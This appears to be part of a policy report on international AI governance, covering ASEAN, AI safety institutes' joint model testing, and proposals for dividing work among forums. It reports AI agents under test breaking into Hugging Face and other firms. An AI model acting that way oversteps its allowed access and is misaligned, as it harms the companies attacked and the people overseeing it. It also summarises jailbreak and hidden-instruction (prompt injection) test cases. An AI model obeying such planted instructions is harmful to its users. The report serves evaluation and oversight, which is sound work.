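Japan has offered ASEAN the most detailed help. In October 2025, it proposed an initiative that, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, would involve developing AI tools together, training people and cooperating on AI strategies or a "legislative framework". A later joint statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, supports discussion of "country-specific" strategies and rules and promises to respect ASEAN's independence. By contrast, EU officials visited the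 region in 2023 to recommend a single model. Japan is unlikely to push ASEAN towards strict regulation, since its own AI law, passed in 2025, has no penalties for companies.

On 17 November 2026, at a summit in Manila, the two sides launched the Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. According to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026), it will look for ways to address new vulnerabilities linked to AI. The partnership is far too recent to have produced anything, but this emphasis is a welcome change, since most of ASEAN's AI agreements have been about economic growth.

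Other governments also pursued AI cooperation in the same two days. South Korea's president proposed closer cooperation with ASEAN on AI, according to *President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN* (2026). India and ASEAN committed to the ethical use of AI in disaster management, including early warnings, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). Malaysia wanted ASEAN to work with China on regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). The United States and ASEAN had already adopted a joint statement on AI at an earlier summit, according to ASEAN's account of the 2025 summit (ASEAN, 2025).

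Having many partners keeps ASEAN from depending on any one of them. But each new partnership requires meetings and reports, and the poorer members have few officials to spare for them. The AI Safety Network could save them some of this work by running one programme for several partners.

Guterres also appealed to ASEAN's leaders about AI in November 2026. All eleven members would have to agree to any joint reply to the UN.

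### Voluntary rules in an unequal bloc

One argument for voluntary rules is that ASEAN's members differ widely. Singapore has an AI industry, specialist regulators and its own testing tools, and its income per person is more than 30 times Cambodia's. A binding rule that suited Singapore would require Cambodia or Timor-Leste to hire experts they don't have, while a rule that every member could enforce might require almost nothing of Singapore.

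Negotiators tend to remove anything demanding from a text that will bind their governments, and ASEAN's consensus rule makes this worse. Because the guide is voluntary, ministers could agree to advice about bias testing and human review that some of them would probably have rejected as law. They could also update it within a year, while the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and then delayed much of it.

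ASEAN's voluntary guide doesn't prevent members from going further. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Both governments acted under national rules, a few days before ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi. The EU's specific ban on AI systems that make such images took effect almost 11 months later.

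That example also supports the opposite argument. The people in those images were protected, late and briefly, because two governments had the legal power to block a foreign product and were willing to use it. The ASEAN Guide did nothing for them, and people in countries with weaker laws did not have that legal protection.

Voluntary rules also work least well on the companies that cause the most trouble. A bank that cares about its reputation may follow the guide carefully, but a predatory lender has no reason to, and a criminal who uses deepfakes to steal savings will ignore it. ASEAN's ministers know that fraud is a serious problem, as the commitments in ASEAN's *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) begin with a working group on online scams. A guide for responsible companies can do little to stop fraud, because that requires police, banks and telecoms regulators to work together.

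The guide leaves an even larger gap around governments' own use of AI, because ASEAN wrote it mainly for commercial uses. It doesn't ban using facial recognition to follow protesters or scoring citizens by their behaviour, and several member governments might want to do these things. ASEAN is unlikely ever to object, because of its principle of non-interference.

On balance, ASEAN was right to begin with a voluntary guide. A regional AI law in 2024 would have been either too weak to have much effect or unenforceable in half of ASEAN's members. But members' unequal capacity to enforce a law becomes a weaker reason for delay each year, and it never applied to the richer members. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could give people a legal right to contest automated decisions about loans or jobs without waiting for Laos. ASEAN could then use the guide to keep those national laws compatible.

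### Who speaks for ASEAN

When only some ASEAN members attend a summit, they speak for themselves. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore did so at Bletchley, and four members did so when they signed the Paris statement. The ASEAN Charter asks governments to try to develop common positions when dealing with outsiders. But even the secretary-general can present ASEAN's views only within a mandate that the members have approved, and the three governments at Bletchley had no mandate to speak for ASEAN.

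Singapore is the ASEAN member that outsiders hear most often. It attended all the early summits, wrote much of what became the ASEAN Guide and has the region's most advanced work on joint testing. In September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that countries needed common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution for AI, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). He was speaking for Singapore rather than for ASEAN, and Indonesia had argued against uniform rules in Geneva two months earlier.

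The distinction will be harder to see in 2027, when Singapore chairs ASEAN. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that Singapore plans to help small businesses adopt AI, provide shared AI tools and make it easier to use data across borders. These plans are much less ambitious than Balakrishnan's proposal to the UN, probably because Singapore knows what the other ten members will accept. Singapore will be chair during the Geneva summit in June and the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact in September. If the members want it to represent them at either, they will first have to agree on what it should say.

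## Joint testing by government AI safety institutes

Officials from Singapore, the UK and the EU test AI models together, although the three disagree about how far to regulate AI. They do this through an international network of AI safety institutes whose members are nine countries and the EU. The UN is not a member, and Singapore represents itself rather than ASEAN.

### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation. Staff give a model tasks to find out, for example, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, write technical guidance and work with their counterparts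 abroad.

The model for government AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, which became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and is now called the AI Security Institute. The US announced its own institute the same month as the summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. By late 2024 Britain had committed about £100 million to its institute until 2030 and hired dozens of researchers, while the US institute had only $10 million for the year and around a dozen staff.

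Other governments gave this work to existing bodies. Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre. The EU's AI Office has a safety unit that does similar work, but the office is also a regulator and can demand access to a model, while the British institute needs the developer's agreement.

Araujo and colleagues also list the main criticisms of the institutes: they neglect subjects such as bias, duplicate the work of standards bodies, and are too close to the companies whose models they test. The last problem is hard to avoid because an institute without legal powers can lose access to a developer's models if it annoys the developer.

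### The network and its new name

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024, building on a statement governments made at the Seoul summit. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists its founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Swift (2024) reported in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* that participants at the launch wanted common testing methods and hoped to avoid a "patchwork" of national rules.

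The members are still the same, but in December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

The new name leaves out "safety", which the US had dropped from its own institute's name that June. The change probably made it easier for the US to stay in the network. It may also have narrowed the network's work, since its first guidance document, from July 2026, does not cover tests of whether a model's safeguards hold.

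### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They mainly wanted to know whether separate teams would get the same results, so they were content to use tests that strong models already did well on. The scores that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published show how far apart the teams were:

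| Institute | School maths | Reading comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way the software picked out the final answer, either of which can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

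The gap on the reading test came from the teams' different instructions, not a bug. The American team had refined its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave basic instructions. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the passage, so a model loses points if it makes one up. Which score is more useful depends on whether the test is meant to simulate a determined attacker, who would refine the instructions too, or an ordinary user, who probably wouldn't.

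The US also ran a test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the American team had written all its worked examples in English, and the members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore led a second exercise, which the network presented around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the US as a participant. The participants tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

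The full set had 699 prompts, including 251 jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm. Human speakers then checked these judgments and made the final decisions.

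The mean share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

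The AI judge's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Its most common mistake was accepting answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. When one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, the model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. Such errors matter because human review is slow and expensive, and large tests depend on automatic scoring.

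The findings are only indicative because Vij and colleagues ran the tests once in each language and had few reviewers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also gave models more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts, according to its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was about AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. The same nine members took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

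Singapore led the first strand, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as asking the agent to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, much lower than the chatbots' rates in the second exercise. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to use its tools. But incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but couldn't finish it, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved.

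The AI judges did worse than before, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language. In one task, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

The institutes also differed over method. The original instructions asked the judge to identify the type of scenario, which the testers already knew. The French team thought this step unnecessary and wrote its own version of the instructions. South Korea repeated the tests with models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one unexplained exception on fraud.

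The EU's AI Office had a bigger part in the hacking strand. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the office was one of three members that ran the tests, and Seah and colleagues name the other two as Britain and Australia. The three members gave two open models 119 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The choice of challenges affected the scores far more than any setting did.

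Faults in the tests were a bigger concern. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A regulator who relied on the raw scores alone could easily have underestimated what the models could do. The write-up's detailed analysis also contradicts its list of key findings on which model did worse at higher randomness settings.

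### Why measurement is easier to agree on than rules

By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should, for example, state the purpose of a test in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider different languages and cultures. The members left five questions open, including how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

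In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. It does not cover agents in detail or explain how to interpret the results.

Leaving out interpretation made agreement much easier. Governments can accept that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking challenges without agreeing on whether that makes it too dangerous to sell, or who should decide. They can also settle many disputes about a score by comparing code, as the three institutes did with the maths test. Better logs won't resolve a dispute about a rule, which is usually about who bears the cost or the risk.

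The same score can then have different consequences. In the EU, a company that has signed the Code of Practice would compare the 60% with the risk tiers it had set, and could not release the model if the risk was unacceptable. Singapore could use the result in its voluntary guidance. Britain had not regulated frontier AI development when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, so its institute could warn the company and ministers but not stop the release.

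The guidance makes this kind of reuse more practical. It notes that the EU's code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and it refers evaluators to a Singaporean starter kit and a draft from the US standards agency NIST. A company could plausibly run one set of tests for the EU, Singapore and the US, which would be interoperability in practice. But the guidance does not guarantee that the EU's AI Office would accept the results.

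Legal differences between countries can still affect measurement. In the second exercise, some prompts asked for help with breaking copyright, and one involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. It remains protected in Britain until the end of 2035, so the same helpful answer could be acceptable in Canada and a failure in Britain. The institutes can share prompts and model answers, but each needs its own marking scheme.

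### Access to models and the change in Washington

Governments promised at Bletchley to test frontier models before release. None of the three joint exercises is known to have done that. The models the institutes named all had open weights, so anyone could download and test them without the developer's help. Every institute except the EU's AI Office normally needs the company's consent to test an unreleased model.

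Some companies have become more willing to give outside evaluators access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key developers have committed to doing so, and discusses how to make the evaluation results useful. The faulty hacking challenges illustrate this problem.

The US government finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Other members of the network haven't seen the method, so they can't easily align their tests with it.

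The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

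The US has not left the network. It contributed software to the third exercise without being listed as a participant, and the July guidance builds mainly on the NIST draft. The American silence is more damaging because the other members have relied on US technical work that they may now have to replace.

### Opening the network to more countries

Only nine of the UN's 193 member states have their own seat in the network. The EU's seat gives the rest of the bloc some representation, but Kenya is the only African member, Singapore is the only one from ASEAN, and Latin America has none.

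China is also absent from the international network. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that the Chinese AI Safety Network had little government involvement and had published little about its work. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025, but it has not joined the international network either. Because China was absent, Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers in the second exercise, and it judged them by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

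Araujo and colleagues suggested that a second wave of institutes, with more emphasis on innovation and the benefits of AI, could appeal to developing countries. They gave the example of India, where people care about safety but think mostly about health, education and farming. Rebecca Finlay's proposal in Geneva to link the institutes' evidence with the UN Scientific Panel's would give other governments some of the benefits of membership without joining. Publishing the guidance already does this to a small extent, since evaluators anywhere can use it.

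A country might not need a full institute to contribute to joint testing. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise and reviewed the answers in Kiswahili. Another government could supply a few native speakers for a single exercise. This would cost far less than building its own testing laboratory and would fill a gap that the American team encountered in 2024.

The argument against greater openness is about security. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and attackers can use a list of successful jailbreaks. Leaked questions can also end up in training data, after which a high score means very little. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold such material, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*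 (2026). Developers might also refuse to hand over unreleased models if the results went to a rival government.

These are good reasons to restrict tests on weapons, serious cyberattacks and unreleased models, but much weaker reasons to keep countries out of the language exercises, which used mostly public test questions and open models. Chinese researchers could review answers in Mandarin without learning anything secret. The US might still object to working with them, but more for political reasons than for security.

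## Proposals for dividing the work among the forums

The summits, the UN, the EU and ASEAN each took up the AI work that suited their members and powers, without an overall plan for dividing it. Researchers have since suggested five main ways to organise the work: a central body, a small summit track for frontier AI, a loose network, a UN that connects the other forums, and regional bodies that start from practical problems. They disagree mostly about how much the forums' work should overlap.

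### When overlap helps and when it hurts

Overlapping bodies can back each other up. When France made safety a minor theme of the 2025 summit, the EU was still writing its Code of Practice, so work on frontier risks continued. Separate bodies can also try different approaches. In a few years, Southeast Asian governments will be able to compare Vietnam's binding AI law with Singapore's voluntary frameworks, which they couldn't do if ASEAN had imposed a single rule.

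Small groups are often quicker too. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of size, but it is plausible that the larger group was slower partly because of its size.

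Having several international bodies becomes harmful when they work against each other. From 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These gases do not damage the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to resolve the conflict between the ozone treaty and efforts to limit climate change.

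Overlap also lets states choose the forum that suits them. Rich countries resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body. They moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind. Weaker groups can also change forums. Campaigners against landmines gave up on a slow forum and won a ban through a separate treaty.

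Attending every meeting is also harder for a ministry with few AI specialists than for a company like Microsoft, which can easily send someone to each. A ministry with two specialists would have to send them to New York for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, to Geneva for the summit in June and back to New York for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September, besides any regional meetings.

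### One central body

Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements. Cihon and colleagues weigh the advantages and disadvantages of centralisation but do not propose a particular institution.

The best argument for a central body is that it could be powerful. The WTO, for example, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with it. A central body would also save money, since governments would pay for only one secretariat and one team of scarce technical experts. Small delegations would have fewer meetings to attend.

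However, central bodies take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If governments had begun negotiating an AI treaty on the day of Guterres's appeal in Barbados, it would enter into force in late 2037 on the same timetable.

A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists would need to win over only one institution, and its rules might not keep up with the technology. If it failed publicly, governments might be less willing to trust later, better proposals. If it survived without achieving much, it could block a more useful alternative.

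The hardest problem is choosing between wide membership and demanding rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. The US left anyway, and the other countries were still bound by the weaker text. An AI body would face the same choice, because the governments with the most advanced AI companies have the most to lose from strict rules.

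Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching the existing bodies for a while to see whether their rules conflict, whether they take steps to complement each other, and whether anyone is filling the gaps.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would grow out of the summits and the network of safety institutes. Governments would first develop common safeguards through the summits. The agency would then monitor compliance, and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres. To make countries join, Belfield proposes barring those without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing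 advanced chips.

This is more practical than it sounds, because so few companies make the equipment. Each of the nuclear goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. But the plan assumes that AI progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling otherwise.

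The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a more recent case for centralisation, recommending a system centred on the UN. Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. They argue that no country can contain a technology whose risks cross borders. They report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that increase probably reflects growing press attention.

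These two plans for a central system conflict over export controls on chips. Belfield would build on the existing controls to reward countries that regulate frontier AI. The World Internet Conference treats such controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that makes cooperation harder. China is unlikely to join an agency whose main incentive depends on controls that China wants to abolish.

### A small summit track for frontier AI

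The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published its plan for the summits shortly before the Paris meeting of February 2025. Lucia Velasco, Robert Trager and 28 co-authors wrote it, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation. The co-authors included Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, and two employees of Google DeepMind.

Under one proposal, each summit would have two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would negotiate on frontier AI, with the leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. In Track 2, a much wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The suggested core group has 15 countries and the EU. It includes the United States and China, but Singapore is the only ASEAN member, and no African or Latin American country is included.

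The rest of the plan is meant to stop each host from starting again:

- **Hosting** would rotate between regions. Core countries in the region whose turn it was would bid, and the core group would choose a host two years ahead.
- **Planning** would fall to the previous, current and next hosts, in the way that three successive EU presidencies share an 18-month programme. A committee of core members would set the agenda for Track 1, and the host would set it for Track 2.
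- **Staff** would be a small team that stayed on from one summit to the next, while each host added its own people. The co-authors thought that a fully independent secretariat would cost too much and reduce flexibility, but that leaving everything to the host would lose records and experience.
- **Interim meetings** of ministers and technical experts would check progress on earlier promises.

Such a committee might have prevented one of the summits' clearest failures. Ministers at Seoul planned shared risk thresholds for the Paris summit, and France, as host, let the subject drop. A standing committee in charge of the frontier agenda would at least have required France to explain why. But the plan gives each host the final say over what its summit produces, so the committee could not have forced France to finish the work.

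The membership list is harder to defend. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes and has written test questions for it, but is not in the suggested core group. Switzerland is also left out, so under the proposal it could not have bid to host the 2027 summit, although the co-authors wanted neutral venues. They say the membership criteria should be open to review. Even so, most countries would discuss AI's benefits separately while a small group dealt with its dangers, and a badly handled danger could affect them all.

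The proposed link to the UN is limited to coordinating calendars, sharing information and trying not to duplicate work. Track 1 could strengthen the link by reporting to the Global Dialogue each year on which promises companies had kept, and by answering questions from governments outside the core group.

### A network of networks

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) think that attempts to consolidate AI governance are premature. Their Brookings commentary, *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compares the existing arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body. If one forum stalls, governments can move the work to another, just as internet traffic takes another route when part of the network fails.

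The G7 is their best example of small groups writing early drafts that larger groups then spread. In 2016, Japan proposed that the G7's digital ministers study AI. The OECD took up the work and adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the G20 then based its own declaration on them. In 2023, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for advanced AI. Dozens of other governments supported it, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report on how they follow it.

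Kerry and colleagues accept that some forums will duplicate each other. They see this as "natural experiments" in which some efforts succeed, some survive and some fail. They also cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of points it connects.

The work of coordination can grow in the same way. Four forums have six possible links between them, while ten have 45, and somebody has to maintain each link by reading drafts and attending meetings. The internet comparison also leaves out the shared technical protocols that let computers pass messages along any route. AI forums have few equivalents, and even the two scientific reports that Bengio leads define loss of control differently.

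International technical standards could supply some of this common language. Kerry and colleagues cite a joint committee of the main standards bodies, with members from 59 countries, which by early 2025 had published 21 AI standards and was developing eight more. They also warn that the internet's designers had to add security and privacy later, which is a good reason to agree on basic safety rules early.

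Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings. Along with Google, they also fund the European think tank where one of the four authors works. Both institutions say donors don't influence their findings. The argument should be judged on its merits, but large technology companies benefit when no single regulator is in charge.

### The UN as a connector

The "Dialogue of Dialogues" at Geneva gave the UN a more modest role than running AI governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) develops this idea, proposing that small coalitions do most of the work. Some might pool computing power, and others might agree on standards for marking AI-generated images or detecting deepfakes. The UN would link these efforts and help other countries use the results.

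It would do this partly by creating "translation keys" between different sets of rules. For example, the EU and Vietnam both have a category for high-risk AI but define it differently. A key could show which uses fall into both categories and which documents satisfy both regulators. A company in Hanoi could then prepare most of its paperwork once.

Chatham House recommends starting with a package that Costa Rica suggested in Geneva, for completion by 2027:

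- shared terminology
- comparable risk categories
- consistent documentation
- compatible systems for reporting incidents
- methods for testing models in many languages

The network of safety institutes has already completed part of the last item. The other items are dull and technical but useful, and governments could finish them without agreeing on who should lead on AI.

Chatham House wants the UN's digital technology office to lead the work, but its comparison of the office with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's aviation agency is too generous. Governments have given those two bodies legal backing. Under the International Health Regulations, for instance, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Nobody has such a duty towards the digital technology office.

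The plan also depends on the next Secretary-General, who can't abolish the Global Dialogue but could neglect it. Governments would then still have the Dialogue's yearly meeting, but not the staff work between meetings that translation keys depend on.

### Regional pluralism

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, start from the countries that most debates about AI governance overlook. They analysed 327 documents from 2015 to 2024 by ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). They sorted the documents by theme with help from a language model, checked the quotations themselves, and found that all four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy.

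The researchers conclude that rules can differ in form and still achieve the same result, which they call functional equivalence. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours controlled trials of new systems, ASEAN asks the organisations that use AI to build in safeguards, and the G20 calls for more representative training data. The researchers want governments to ask whether a partner's rules achieve the same result rather than whether its law looks the same. They note that the EU, which judges foreign data protection laws by their similarity to its own, had approved only 16 in seven years.

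Their other main idea is to begin with problems rather than principles. They argue that a treaty on AI ethics would probably fail, while a project on flood prediction or literacy could start immediately and build trust. For each subject, the region with the most experience would lead. They suggest the African Union and ASEAN for farming, APEC for medical diagnosis and ASEAN for cybersecurity.

This approach is good at finding problems that richer countries miss. ASEAN's very small businesses employ about 117 million people, many of them without formal contracts. A rule that protects workers through their employer's legal department doesn't help a street vendor whose loan depends on an AI score, so the vendor needs protection built into the lending tool.

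Turobov and colleagues also answer the objection that regional bodies can't enforce anything. They argue that a country without trained staff can't carry out complex safety checks even if the law requires them, so training may improve compliance more than the threat of a fine. This is convincing for governments that want to comply, but less so for companies that don't.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers studied what the organisations wrote and did not measure whether lenders in Manila treat applicants as fairly as lenders in Madrid. They write that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards against bias, but their source is the voluntary ASEAN Guide. They also rely on official statements to deny that regions will compete by weakening their rules. Thailand's retreat from its first, stricter draft suggests that pressure can weaken rules as well as strengthen them.

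### Testing the proposals on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table shows what each forum's rules and promises provided for in such a case.

| | Whom OpenAI had to tell | Who could investigate | Who could pass on the lessons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU law | The AI Office, if the incident was serious enough | The AI Office, with full powers from 2 August | The AI Office, but it has no duty to tell other forums |
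| Summit promises | Nobody | Safety institutes, if OpenAI cooperated | The institutes' network and the next summit |
| UN | Nobody | Nobody; the Scientific Panel can only study evidence it is able to obtain | The Scientific Panel, to all 193 members |
| ASEAN | Nobody | National authorities, under their own laws | The AI Safety Network, if someone informs it |

Only EU law gave OpenAI a duty to report, and it is unclear which incidents that duty covers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI made although the Act may not have required one. In another case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI sent no official report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's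 *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be. The Commission could clarify this by publishing examples of incidents that must be reported.

The EU is also the only forum that can compel companies to answer questions. On 6 December it was still studying replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal proceedings could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The proceedings would cover AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. If lawyers persuade a court that the AI Act doesn't apply to models under test, no forum will have the power to investigate another break-in by such a model.

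The biggest gap is in sharing what investigators learn. A hospital in Jakarta or a bank in Nairobi may use models from Hugging Face, and its security staff would want to know how the agents got in. The AI Office is well placed to help because it receives incident reports and belongs to the network of safety institutes. But it is not required to share a summary with the network, and most countries do not belong to the network.

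A central body with inspectors could close all three gaps, but not for many years. In the meantime, the small summit track could help most with investigation. Its core group would include the American government, which has authority over OpenAI, along with the EU and most of the governments that have safety institutes. They could agree to examine serious incidents together. Speed would be a problem, because the next summit was 11 months away when the break-in happened, but the Oxford plan's interim meetings would shorten the wait.

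The Paris Call of November 2026 is an early version of this. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed its promise to warn others about serious incidents, but the US government did not.

The network of networks comes closest to describing what happened after the break-in. The EU questioned OpenAI, the UN Scientific Panel published an assessment in September, and France collected new promises in November, all without anyone having to give orders. This supports Kerry and colleagues' argument that several centres can respond in parallel. But in a network without a coordinator, nobody is responsible for checking that the information reaches ASEAN or Africa.

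The UN could do that job with few resources. Every forum could use the same short form, recording what the system was doing, how people noticed the problem, how they stopped it and what others should check. A company would send the full version to the AI Office. Once the victim had repaired the weakness, the AI Office would remove trade secrets and send a summary to the UN, which would pass it to ASEAN's AI Safety Network and its counterparts elsewhere. The compatible incident reporting in Costa Rica's package would be enough to start this.

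Regional pluralism would help least with the investigation. Turobov and colleagues want ASEAN to lead on cybersecurity, but ASEAN could not have obtained the facts from an American company. Its network would be more useful afterwards, for turning a technical summary into advice that a small bank in Laos could follow.

### What each proposal needs from the United States and China

| Proposal | From the United States | From China | Without them |
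| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central body | Inspections of its companies; in Belfield's version, chip exports tied to certification | Inspections by a body it may not trust | Could advise but not control frontier AI |
| Small summit track | A seat in the core group and support for shared limits | The same | Loses most of its purpose without the US; partly works without China |
| Network of networks | Participation where it chooses | Participation where it chooses | Works, but may leave frontier risks uncovered |
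| UN as connector | No obstruction; ideally, summaries of incidents | The same, and standards compatible with the UN's | Works for most countries' rules |
| Regional pluralism | Acceptance that partners will also work with China | Acceptance that partners will also work with the US | Works for everyday uses of AI, hardly at all for frontier training |

The more a proposal would restrict frontier developers, the more it needs the United States and China, the two governments least willing to accept outside control. Kerry and colleagues expected only limited cooperation between them at the UN, although each had supported the other's 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI. Chatham House acknowledges that the UN, in its connecting role, can't bind either country.

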